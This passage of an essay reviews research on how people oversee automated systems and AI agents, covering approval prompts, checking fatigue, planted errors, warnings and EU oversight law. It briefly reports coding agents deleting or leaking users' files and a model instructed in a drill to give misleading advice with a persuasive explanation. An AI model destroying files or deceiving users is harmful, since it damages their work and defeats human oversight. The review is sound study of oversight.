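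They then approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. This comparison is slightly unfair, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, so those who did see one may have been more permissive. But when the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically are included, 60.4% of this group's overreach actions still went ahead.

Yan's experiment can't show why. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported high control over the assistant, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach participants stopped.

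The participants also had nothing real to lose. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. The result was similar without these later recruits, but only 16 people remained in the group.

Choosing "ask" is understandable because participants couldn't know, when they wrote their rules, that every private-information action in the scripted day would be overreach. "Never" would have blocked all of these actions without blocking any legitimate ones. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of programmers said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time.

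Software could instead infer a user's rules from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. One interviewee said he had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read nothing the agent produced. A tool that learned from his behaviour during that time would infer that he trusted it completely.

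Another possibility is to show reviewers only the riskiest actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and argues that sending her more actions can make the system less safe. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer who sees a short selection stops 17% of the dangerous commands in it, while one who sees everything stops 5%. If the selection contains 70% of all dangerous commands, the first reviewer stops about 12% of the total, more than twice as many as the second. The first reviewer stops more as long as the selection contains at least 30% of the dangerous commands.

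This works only if answering many prompts itself lowers the catch rate, which Anthropic's experiment doesn't establish. The model is not a study of people. A shorter list didn't help Yan's participants, but even the longer one had only 18 actions, which may have been too few to tire anyone.

### When reading the prompt doesn't help

In these experiments, people could tell from the prompt that the action was dangerous or unwanted. Real prompts are often less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from a website where programmers report software problems. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm.

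Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports involved both. For example, a prompt may name the setup script the agent would run but not show what the script would do to the user's files, so even a user who reads it carefully can't tell whether to refuse.

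In the formula p × d × L, an uninformative prompt lowers d, the chance that a person who checks will find the fault. If d is close to zero, reading the prompt isn't worth even a few seconds, however large the possible loss. Approving such a prompt without reading it may therefore be reasonable, but the user may learn to treat informative prompts the same way.

Users can also remove a protection for one task and be harmed by its absence in another. One person in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off an agent's delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

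Like the crash investigations, the collection of reports can't show how often any of this happens, because people rarely file a report when they refuse a bad command or when automatic approval does no harm. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports where their awareness was known, but that figure may be a poor guide to ordinary use, because people can report only damage they discover.

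## What keeps people checking?

A company that wants users to read its agent's approval prompts could make each prompt quicker to read or make reading them useful more often. The two changes can have exactly the same value under the break-even formula, p × d × L > c. Roth and colleagues compared these two kinds of change in the fourth study of *Click Or Skip*, and people responded to them very differently.

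Forty people played three problems for 100 trials each. On every trial they could choose a risky option, which won 10 points 10% of the time and otherwise lost 1, or a safe option, which always gave 0. They could also press "Check", which gave them the better of the two for a fee. In the first problem the fee was 0.2 points on three trials in four and 1.4 points on the rest, an average of 0.5.

Checking earned an average of 0.5 points per trial, compared with 0.1 for the long shot and 0 for the safe product. But on every trial, picking the right product without checking would have earned more, because it avoided the fee. In the second problem, the fee was a fifth as large. In the third, the fee was the same as in the first, but each check earned a bonus of 0.4 points. Each change raised the average value of checking to 0.9 points.

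| Problem | Average value of checking | Trials on which checking was best | Predicted checking | Actual checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fee | 0.5 | 0% | 32% | 17.7% |
| Fee cut to a fifth | 0.9 | 0% | 37% | 27.3% |
| Full fee plus a bonus | 0.9 | 75% | 58% | 60% |

The predictions come from the naive sampler, adapted to three options. In this model, a person uses a small sample of remembered trials to pick a favourite between the long shot and the safe product, then draws a second small sample to help compare that favourite with checking.

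Suppose a participant prefers the safe product and recalls two trials, neither of which had a winning long shot. Checking on those trials would have lost her at least 0.4 points in total at the full fee and at least 0.08 at the reduced one. Cutting the fee makes this frequent loss smaller, but the safe product would have lost nothing, so she skips the check at either fee. The bonus turns the usual fee of 0.2 points into a gain of 0.2, so with the bonus she checks unless one of the two trials had the high fee.

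Everyone played the full-fee problem first. Half got the lower fee next and half got the bonus, so the comparison between those two is fair. It is less clear how well the bonus would work in an office, because in the experiment one click was a complete check. A bonus for opening a delivery note would also reward a clerk who opened it without reading it.

The checking rates all come from trials on which the lower fee or the bonus was in force, so they can't show whether people would keep checking after it ended. Experience did carry over from one problem to the next. On the first trial, 73% of participants checked. After 100 trials in which checking was never the best choice, only 46% and 38% checked at the start of the next problem, even though the researchers had told them the problem was new.

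### Rewards for getting the answer right

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested a reward in a setting closer to everyday AI use. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own without scrutiny. The news report *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes their three experiments.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online tried seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Those who worked alone got about 46% right. The others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had rigged to be confidently wrong on some puzzles. They got 71% right when it gave the correct answer and about 31% when it didn't. They consulted it on more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice about 80% of the time. In the second experiment,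 with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy overall, but people still relied heavily on the chatbot.

The third experiment had 450 participants. Half of them could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others.

The experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. The feedback also showed that this particular chatbot was often wrong, which was a good reason to trust it less. A clerk who approves a bad invoice gets no such feedback. Even with both, participants accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Seven puzzles are also too few to show whether the improvement would have lasted.

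### Planting faults on purpose

Employers can supply some of the missing feedback by planting faults for operators to find. Many airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, she gets a message that it was a test. If she lets the bag through, she gets a message that she missed it, so she receives feedback even on a bag she barely looked at.

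*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing the same with AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly puts mistakes into the advice and sees whether users reject them. It can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI to mislead. When the researchers told GPT-4o Mini to mislead, it wrote a convincing explanation for a wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it normally got right. After a drill, the organisation checks whether the drill caused any harm and talks to the people it tested. It warns those who accepted the mistakes, then gives them a course if they keep accepting them.

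The accounts clerk spots 80% of the errors in the invoices she checks, but she finds one in only 1 of every 250 checks. To raise that to 1 in 20, the office would have to plant errors in about 575 of every 10,000 invoices. If she checked all 10,000, she would find 40 real errors and 460 planted ones.

Raising the share of checks that find something from 1 in 250 to 1 in 20 would increase an operator's checking rate from about 2% to 22%, if she behaved like a naive sampler who recalls between one and nine cases. It would also make the feedback trap less likely. If she gives up when her first 50 checks find nothing, her chance of giving up at that point would fall from 82% to 8%.

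The rise to 22% is smaller than Roth and colleagues' bonus result might suggest. Their bonus made checking the best choice on three trials in four, while these planted errors make it the best choice on one in 20. The sampler would check half the time only if 1 check in 7 found something. The calculation also assumes that the clerk values finding a planted error at more than nine minutes of her time, which may be too much to expect when the only reward is a message on a screen.

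Planted errors take up other people's time as well. In this example, each extra check saves the office a net minute on average, after counting the minute the check takes. Raising the checking rate from 2% to 22% therefore saves about 2,000 minutes per 10,000 invoices. Creating, tracking and undoing the 575 planted errors would cancel that saving if each one took three and a half minutes.

Planted errors might have a second benefit that this calculation leaves out, because making errors more common should weaken the prevalence effect. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe's team reported countering that effect with short bursts of retraining in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. People then kept a good threshold through later periods with rare targets and no feedback. This is evidence that the effect of retraining can outlast it, at least within an experiment. It also suggests that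 an office might get some of the benefit from an occasional practice session instead of planting errors among live invoices all day.

One objection to planted faults is that people may learn to recognise them. If every planted error in the accounts office is a wrong total, the clerk can catch them all by checking only the totals. The clerk's record would then look perfect while real errors in quantities got through. To avoid this, the planted errors need to resemble the ones the program misses, but the office may not know what those look like.

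Planted errors may also make people trust the program too little. A clerk who finds hundreds of errors that the program seems to have missed could decide that it is useless, unless the office tells her at once which ones were planted. Hunter and colleagues warn that users might become too reluctant to accept good advice, feel anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

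A planted fault can do damage if the person accepts it and nobody withdraws it in time. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid drills during medical emergencies, and that nuclear command and control drills take place only in a separate training environment. People may behave differently there because they know they are training.

Drills can also flag the wrong people. Hunter and colleagues would flag a medical student as potentially over-reliant for failing to report just one wrong diagnosis. But a clerk who checks every invoice and spots 80% of errors has a 20% chance of missing any one planted error, and an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten. Missing three in a row is much stronger evidence of over-reliance, because she would do that only 0.8% of the time.

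Hunter and colleagues report no trial of reliance drills, but they compare them to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. The evidence on those simulations is discouraging. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported on ten such campaigns covering more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who received training when they fell for a fake email did only about two percentage points better than those who received none. Everyone in the study got fake emails, so it tested the effect of the training, not whether the emails themselves kept people alert.

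### Frequent small penalties

A missed plant also lets a supervisor penalise someone for not checking. In the inspection game, a rational person responds to the average penalty, so a large, rare fine deters as well as a small, frequent one with the same average. People who learn from experience, however, should respond mainly to how often they are fined.

Suppose skipping a check saves the clerk one minute. Her supervisor could penalize 15% of skipped checks by taking away 10 minutes of break time each, or 0.5% of them by taking away 300 minutes each. Either way, she loses an average of 1.5 minutes per skipped check, so she would always check if she knew the odds. But a naive sampler who recalls between one and nine cases would check about 52% of the time under the small, frequent penalty and 2.5% of the time under the large, rare one.

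Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues tested this idea in 2021, in four studies with 816 participants who had repeated chances to break a rule for gain. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines of the same average value, even when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance. The advantage was larger when inspections were rarer and disappeared when both policies inspected people fairly often, as expected if people neglect only rare outcomes. These comparisons measured behavior while the fines were in force, so they provide little evidence about what happens once inspections stop.

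Ido Erev and colleagues argued in 2010 for gentle enforcement, in which a supervisor responds mildly to every violation she sees. They supported it with simulations, laboratory experiments and an attempt to reduce cheating in university exams. For people who learn from experience, it worked in the simulations only if the chance of detection was high enough. It would therefore be of little use to a supervisor who can't see whether the clerk looked at an invoice, unless she planted errors or had a record of what the clerk opened. Mild penalties also suit planted errors better than severe penalties do, because a careful person will sometimes miss an error.

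Penalties can make things worse if people can avoid them by doing something more dangerous. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) had 85 people choose repeatedly between three options. The safe one gave 3 points 45% of the time and nothing otherwise. A moderately risky one usually gave 2 points but had a 3% chance of an "accident" that lost 20. A very risky one usually gave 1.5 points and had a 6% chance of the same accident. The researchers then taxed the moderately risky option by reducing the points it usually gave.

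| Tax on the moderate risk | Chose safe | Chose moderate risk | Chose high risk | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8% |

The small tax moved people to the safe option. The larger tax cut the moderate risk's usual payoff to 1.2 points, below the high risk's usual 1.5, and some people switched to the high risk even though it earned much less on average than either of the other options. The larger tax had almost none of the smaller one's benefit, but it left people no worse off than with no tax.

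The higher tax's disadvantage shrank as people gained experience in the first experiment, so Yakobi and colleagues ran a second with 161 people and a safe option that paid a fixed amount. This time the disadvantage persisted. Over the last 75 of 100 trials, doubling the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 points raised the share of high-risk choices from 10% to 49% when the safe option paid 0.6 points, and from 4% to 33% when it paid 1.35. The accident rate rose from 2.5% to 3.6% with the lower safe payment and from 1.9% to 2.3% with the higher one.

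Users of coding agents may face a similar choice. They can read each approval prompt, approve it after a glance, or turn prompts off. If a company makes glancing more tiresome, for instance by making users wait ten seconds before approving, some will read the prompt while they wait. Others may turn prompts off, which is more dangerous than glancing. Nobody in these experiments supervised an agent, but many users of Claude Code have already found ways to avoid its prompts.

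Models in which people recall an average of 13 to 24 past cases fitted these experiments best, compared with an average of five in the version Roth and colleagues used. If the accounts clerk recalled between one and 47 cases, an average of 24, planting enough errors to reward 1 check in 20 would raise her checking rate from 9% to 63%. This assumes that each discovery is worth more than 47 minutes to her. The benefit of planting errors therefore depends heavily on how many cases people recall, which researchers haven't settled.

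### Warnings before and after safe experience

Warning people is easier than changing their payoffs, but a warning's effect depends on when it comes. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) reports experiments in which people chose 100 times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some people read a warning about the loss before they started. Others read it after 50 choices and were told that the risk had been there from the beginning.

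In the second half of the experiment, people who had read the warning late took more risks than those who had read it earlier, even though everyone had now read the same warning. In versions that showed the payoffs of both buttons, everyone had also seen the same 50 uneventful results.

| Version | Risky choices in the second half, early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Results of both buttons shown | 53% | 80% |
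| Same, with any loss revealed only at the end | 46% | 71% |

Part of the reason was habit, because people tended to repeat their earlier choices. Barron and colleagues estimate that differences in habit by the halfway point explained 10% to 30% of the gap. The rest came from a lasting difference in willingness to take the risk, so the early warning still had an effect at the end of the session.

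Something similar seems to have happened with cisapride, a stomach drug that received a prominent safety warning in the United States in 1995. According to a study that Barron and colleagues cite, use by new patients fell 17% after the warning, while use by repeat patients rose 2%. Repeat patients may have needed the drug more, which is why the random assignment in the experiments matters.

An early warning did not help if people only watched at first. In another version, participants saw 50 results from both buttons before making any choices. Those who had read the warning before watching then took the risk 77% of the time, and the timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference. A long demonstration in which everything goes well could therefore weaken a warning that a new operator has just read. It may be better to warn her as she starts making decisions herself.

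The risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, so these people weren't necessarily making a mistake by choosing it. But when Barron and colleagues fully described both buttons to another group and asked them to commit to 100 plays in advance, only about a quarter preferred the risky one. The early warning brought people's choices closer to this second group's preference.

### When accurate figures make people bolder

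An employer who regularly reports how often the automation fails can make operators less careful if failures are rare. In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015) had 89 students choose squares on a grid with a safe area and a risky one. A safe square usually lost 2 pence. A risky square usually lost 1 penny but had a 1 in 200 chance of losing £2. The average loss was about the same in both areas, and the odds stayed on the screen throughout.

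On every other trial, some students also saw a summary of what all 130 squares in each area had just produced. They chose the risky area 34% more often than students who saw only their own results. Students who saw the result of one random square in each area chose the risky area 39% more often.

Nearly half of the summaries would have shown the danger by including at least one £2 loss. People became slightly more careful after seeing a loss, although that could have been chance, and seeing two or more had no more effect than seeing one. They mostly saw a long list of squares on which the risky area had done better.

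Two later experiments gave information only about the risky area and started people far inside the safe one. Both found smaller differences in the same direction, but the overall effects could have been due to chance. In the second, the risky area was about 25% worse on average, and the pattern continued over 400 trials. Yechiam and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the effect doesn't fade quickly, but less certain evidence of its size.

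A monthly report showing the clerk that the program handled 9,950 of 10,000 invoices correctly is like one of these summaries. The figure is accurate, but it gives her many reasons to skip a check. The office might do better to show her the 50 errors and how much trouble each one caused, though these experiments didn't test this.

### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

Warnings about AI errors have had some success in recent experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A supposed AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures, and it was always wrong about one type of picture, which came up ten times. The students then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

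| What students read beforehand | Errors on the misleading pictures, with the AI | Errors on the same type, after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the AI's advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of the AI's advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Students who read nothing followed the wrong advice more often as the task went on, while the others stayed about equally careful. However, the only difference between groups too large to put down to chance was between the first and last rows, in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The experiment doesn't show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", or that the protection lasted after the AI was gone.

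A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, gives better evidence that it can last. Some participants read a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. They made errors on about 17% of the misleading pictures, compared with 30% for people who had read only that AI can reduce human error. The difference remained after the AI stopped giving advice, with error rates of about 14% and 28%, but the whole task took only about 14 minutes.

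In a third experiment, people who had read the warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked alone. The warning reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it, as with Skitka's students.

Warnings don't seem to work mainly by correcting people's estimates of how often the AI is wrong. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy guessed 22% afterwards, closer than either of the other groups, but they still made the most errors, including following the AI when it was wrong.

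It is also unclear whether a warning would help against rarer errors. This AI was wrong on one picture in six, so a participant who took the warning seriously soon saw that it was justified. Someone who reads the same warning about a program that errs once in 200 cases will go a long time without seeing an error, so the warning will seem unjustified.

### Letting people see failures in training

Training can expose operators to automation failures before they start work. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this approach in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated diagnostic aid. Participants who encountered failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who didn't, but this exposure didn't eliminate complacency.

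The kind of failure operators have seen may affect which errors they check for. In the life-support study described earlier, students who had seen the aid miss faults in training checked more while it was silent, but most students in the study still followed its false diagnosis. An operator who has only seen a program miss things may not expect it to give a wrong answer.

Neither experiment followed people through months of uneventful work. If operators draw on a few remembered cases, the effect of training should fade. If a trainee sees 10 diagnoses, two of them wrong, and recalls five at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five is wrong. After another 200 diagnoses at work, all correct, the chance falls to about 5%. People don't recall cases entirely at random, so a memorable failure would fade more slowly, but the calculation suggests repeating the training. Wolfe's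 short bursts of retraining follow the same logic.

### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, automatic thinking at the moment of decision. Another made people wait for the AI's recommendation, and the third made them ask for it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues report in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025) that these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. People gave the lowest ratings to the methods that worked best, so it would be hard to keep those methods in a product that users can leave or reconfigure.

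Answering before seeing the program's output works particularly well at preventing people from missing something the program didn't flag. If a radiologist records a shadow before learning that the program left the scan unmarked, she has already noticed it, though she can still change her mind. The trivia teams that agreed on an answer before seeing the AI's suggestions rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

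But if the clerk has to judge each invoice before she sees the program's verdict, she spends the full minute on every one, even when the program is good enough that she should be checking none. The method therefore suits decisions that deserve a person's full attention anyway, and is little help to someone who supervises hundreds of routine actions.

It may also work less well when the AI produces text instead of a yes or no. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people each complete eight tasks, answering employees' questions from a company document. An AI suggested replies, some with invented information. One method made people write their own reply before they saw the AI's, another made them read the document first, and a third used highlighting.

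The methods improved the replies' overall quality but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented information. Some people wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's text at the end, even when the two contradicted each other. They could keep both in a written reply, whereas a yes-or-no question would have required them to choose.

People who had to write first did not carry the habit over to tasks without that requirement. They used more of the AI's text on those tasks, and the researchers suggest they may have been making up for the effort they had already spent.

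## Can a required human check be counted as a safeguard?

Companies and governments often count the person who oversees an automated system as one of its safeguards. Suppose a program in an accounts office misses 10% of invoice errors and a clerk catches 80% of those. The office can then claim that her checks cut the share of errors that get through from 10% to 2%. That claim is true only if she does catch 80%, and requiring her to check every invoice doesn't ensure that she will.

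### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why the human part of such a system may be weaker than its designers expect. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. By the time an operator takes over, something has usually gone wrong already, and the automation may have hidden the early signs by compensating for them. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes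 came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator may have no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

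Much of the later evidence supports her. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, Strauch considers the problems unresolved and links a lack of manual practice to a later aviation accident. The fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, if real, would be another example. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to identify where the problems persist.

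But the half-hour limit is too strict as a general rule. Mackworth's observers got worse after half an hour but still caught most of the signals. The British rail signallers were still monitoring after five years or more, because their system needed regular intervention, which kept them in practice. Bainbridge expected this. She wrote that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

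### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the provision, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Providers must also supply each system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

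- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

*EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, notes that Article 26(2) makes the organisation that uses the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

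None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in *Article 113 entry into force and application*, applies the oversight requirement from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

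Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but in experiments, warnings about AI errors have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce, and that focusing on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a day. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer has recognised the bias.

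### Rules that assume people can do the job

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green's main objection is that these policies assume abilities people mostly don't show when tested.

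He cites police in London who judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output is a common proposal for helping overseers, but it can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

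A judge who departs from a risk score isn't necessarily mistaken, because the score leaves out things a judge has to consider. That defence is weaker for the racial differences. Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Overseers can therefore be effective in some settings, but a general rule can't be based on the assumption that they will be.

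None of the policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it. Under some guidance, regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if reviewers agree with it too often. This is a poor test, because the accounts clerk would disagree with her program on only 0.4% of invoices even if she checked every one. A careless clerk could disagree more often by rejecting invoices at random.

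Green's other objection is that a human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. Green replies that the tool has no purpose if it may not affect sentences, and that if it does affect them, the judge's discretion is weak protection against its errors.

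The check can also shift blame onto the operator and away from the people who chose the system and set her working conditions. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, investigators criticised both the company and the operator, but prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that an agency provide a written justification for using an algorithm and evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the justification won approval.

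### What a catch rate doesn't measure

An overseer can be worth having even if she catches few errors. Green himself describes the principle that officials should respond to a person's circumstances, and the concern that people often can't inspect or challenge an automated decision. An overseer who can explain a decision, hear an objection and take responsibility addresses both.

The accounts clerk may also be able to stop the system. If she misses thirty wrong invoices but five suppliers complain, she can switch the program off before it processes more. How much this helps depends on how soon someone notices the harm, how quickly she can act and whether the office can undo the damage. Stopping the system would do little good after a missed tumour or a missile launch.

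Appeals may be easier to judge than routine cases because a higher share of them involve errors and the person affected can provide new information. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 20% of the people affected by those errors appeal, compared with 1% of everyone else. The reviewer would see 20 errors among 119 appeals, or about one in six, instead of one in 100, but would never see the other 80 errors. Green similarly criticizes appeals for placing the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may lack the knowledge or money to pursue them.

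A person with the power to overrule a computer is also not enough of a safeguard if she believes the computer over the people who complain. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. Despite substantial evidence of errors, the system's users preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were involved in theft and fraud.

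The reply to Green therefore justifies keeping people involved for reasons other than catching errors, but not assuming that they catch them. An organisation that relies on people for appeals or emergency stops also needs evidence of how well those work, such as how long a stop takes and how many valid appeals succeed.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

If people add little on some cases, an organisation could ask them to check only the others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), using the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw a probability, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that each statement was true. The researchers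 had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were in fact true.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had simply followed the AI. They did better than the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right when it gave even odds. They did worse when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, mainly because they were too confident in their own information. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave even odds.

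In the second stage, about 2,000 other people worked under different arrangements:

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The figure for the AI alone is its accuracy on all the statements. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked best, and showing people the AI's probability for the cases they judged made no clear difference.

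Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. On its own, the model was right 86.4% of the time. If it passed its least certain 13.9% of statements to people, accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. If so, requiring a person to make the final decision would add errors in this task.

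The AI can be confident and wrong, and nobody catches those errors at the time because nobody looks at the cases it decides. The policy allows for some errors, since a calibrated system that is 95% sure will be wrong in about one case in 20. But its probabilities may become inaccurate when the cases change, and they can be right on average but far too high for one unusual group. The researchers note that a designer can recalibrate the system as conditions slowly shift, but this requires correct answers to compare it with, and a sudden change could do damage before the system is recalibrated.

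The policy also treats all errors as equally bad. If one kind of error could kill someone, even a 1% chance of it may justify a check. But the experiment gives little reason to expect that check to be careful, since people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The drop in effort made their own judgement only modestly worse, mainly on statements the AI confidently rated as false.

One safeguard is to have people judge a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 cases with 99% confidence, and reviewers who spot 80% of errors judge 200 of them. If that confidence is accurate, they should find one or two errors. If the cases have changed and the AI's accuracy has fallen to 95%, they should find about eight. An organisation that investigates whenever reviewers find five or more would detect this fall about nine times in ten, and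 would investigate needlessly about once in 40 samples. The sample would correct few of the AI's errors, but it could show that the AI's confidence is no longer accurate.

### Adding a second checker

If one person misses too many errors, an organisation can add a second checker. The AI Act requires this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

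If two people each wrongly accept 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. In practice they look at the same blurred image and the same computer suggestion, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In a study Skitka and her colleagues published in 2000, pairs of students did not do significantly better than students working alone. Bainbridge noticed a related problem with calling in a more experienced supervisor, who will also have lost the necessary skills without practice.

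Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses in a children's hospital prepare and give more than 5,000 doses. The rules required a double check for about 3,500 doses, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could have influenced the second nurse's answer. The researchers found no clear link between the required double checks and fewer errors. Too few checks were independent to show how well independent checks would have worked.

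Each checker may also leave the work to the other, even if both are conscientious. Suppose the accounts office gives every invoice to two clerks. The first clerk's one-minute check still saves an average of 2 minutes. Once she has checked, only a fifth of the errors remain, so her colleague's check isn't worth making because it takes a minute and saves only 0.4 minutes.

If neither clerk knows whether the other has checked an invoice, both may reasonably skip some. When they check at the same rate, further checks stop being worthwhile once each clerk checks 62.5% of invoices. Each then catches half the errors, and together they catch 75% if their mistakes are independent. One clerk who knew that no one else was checking would check every invoice and catch 80% of the errors, in less total time.

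A second check is more useful when the possible loss is large enough to justify both checks, each person has a clear duty to check, and each records an answer before seeing the other's. The AI Act's requirement that two people verify a match "separately" suggests a similar independence, but the organisation would still have to find out whether they work separately in practice.

### Evidence for counting the check

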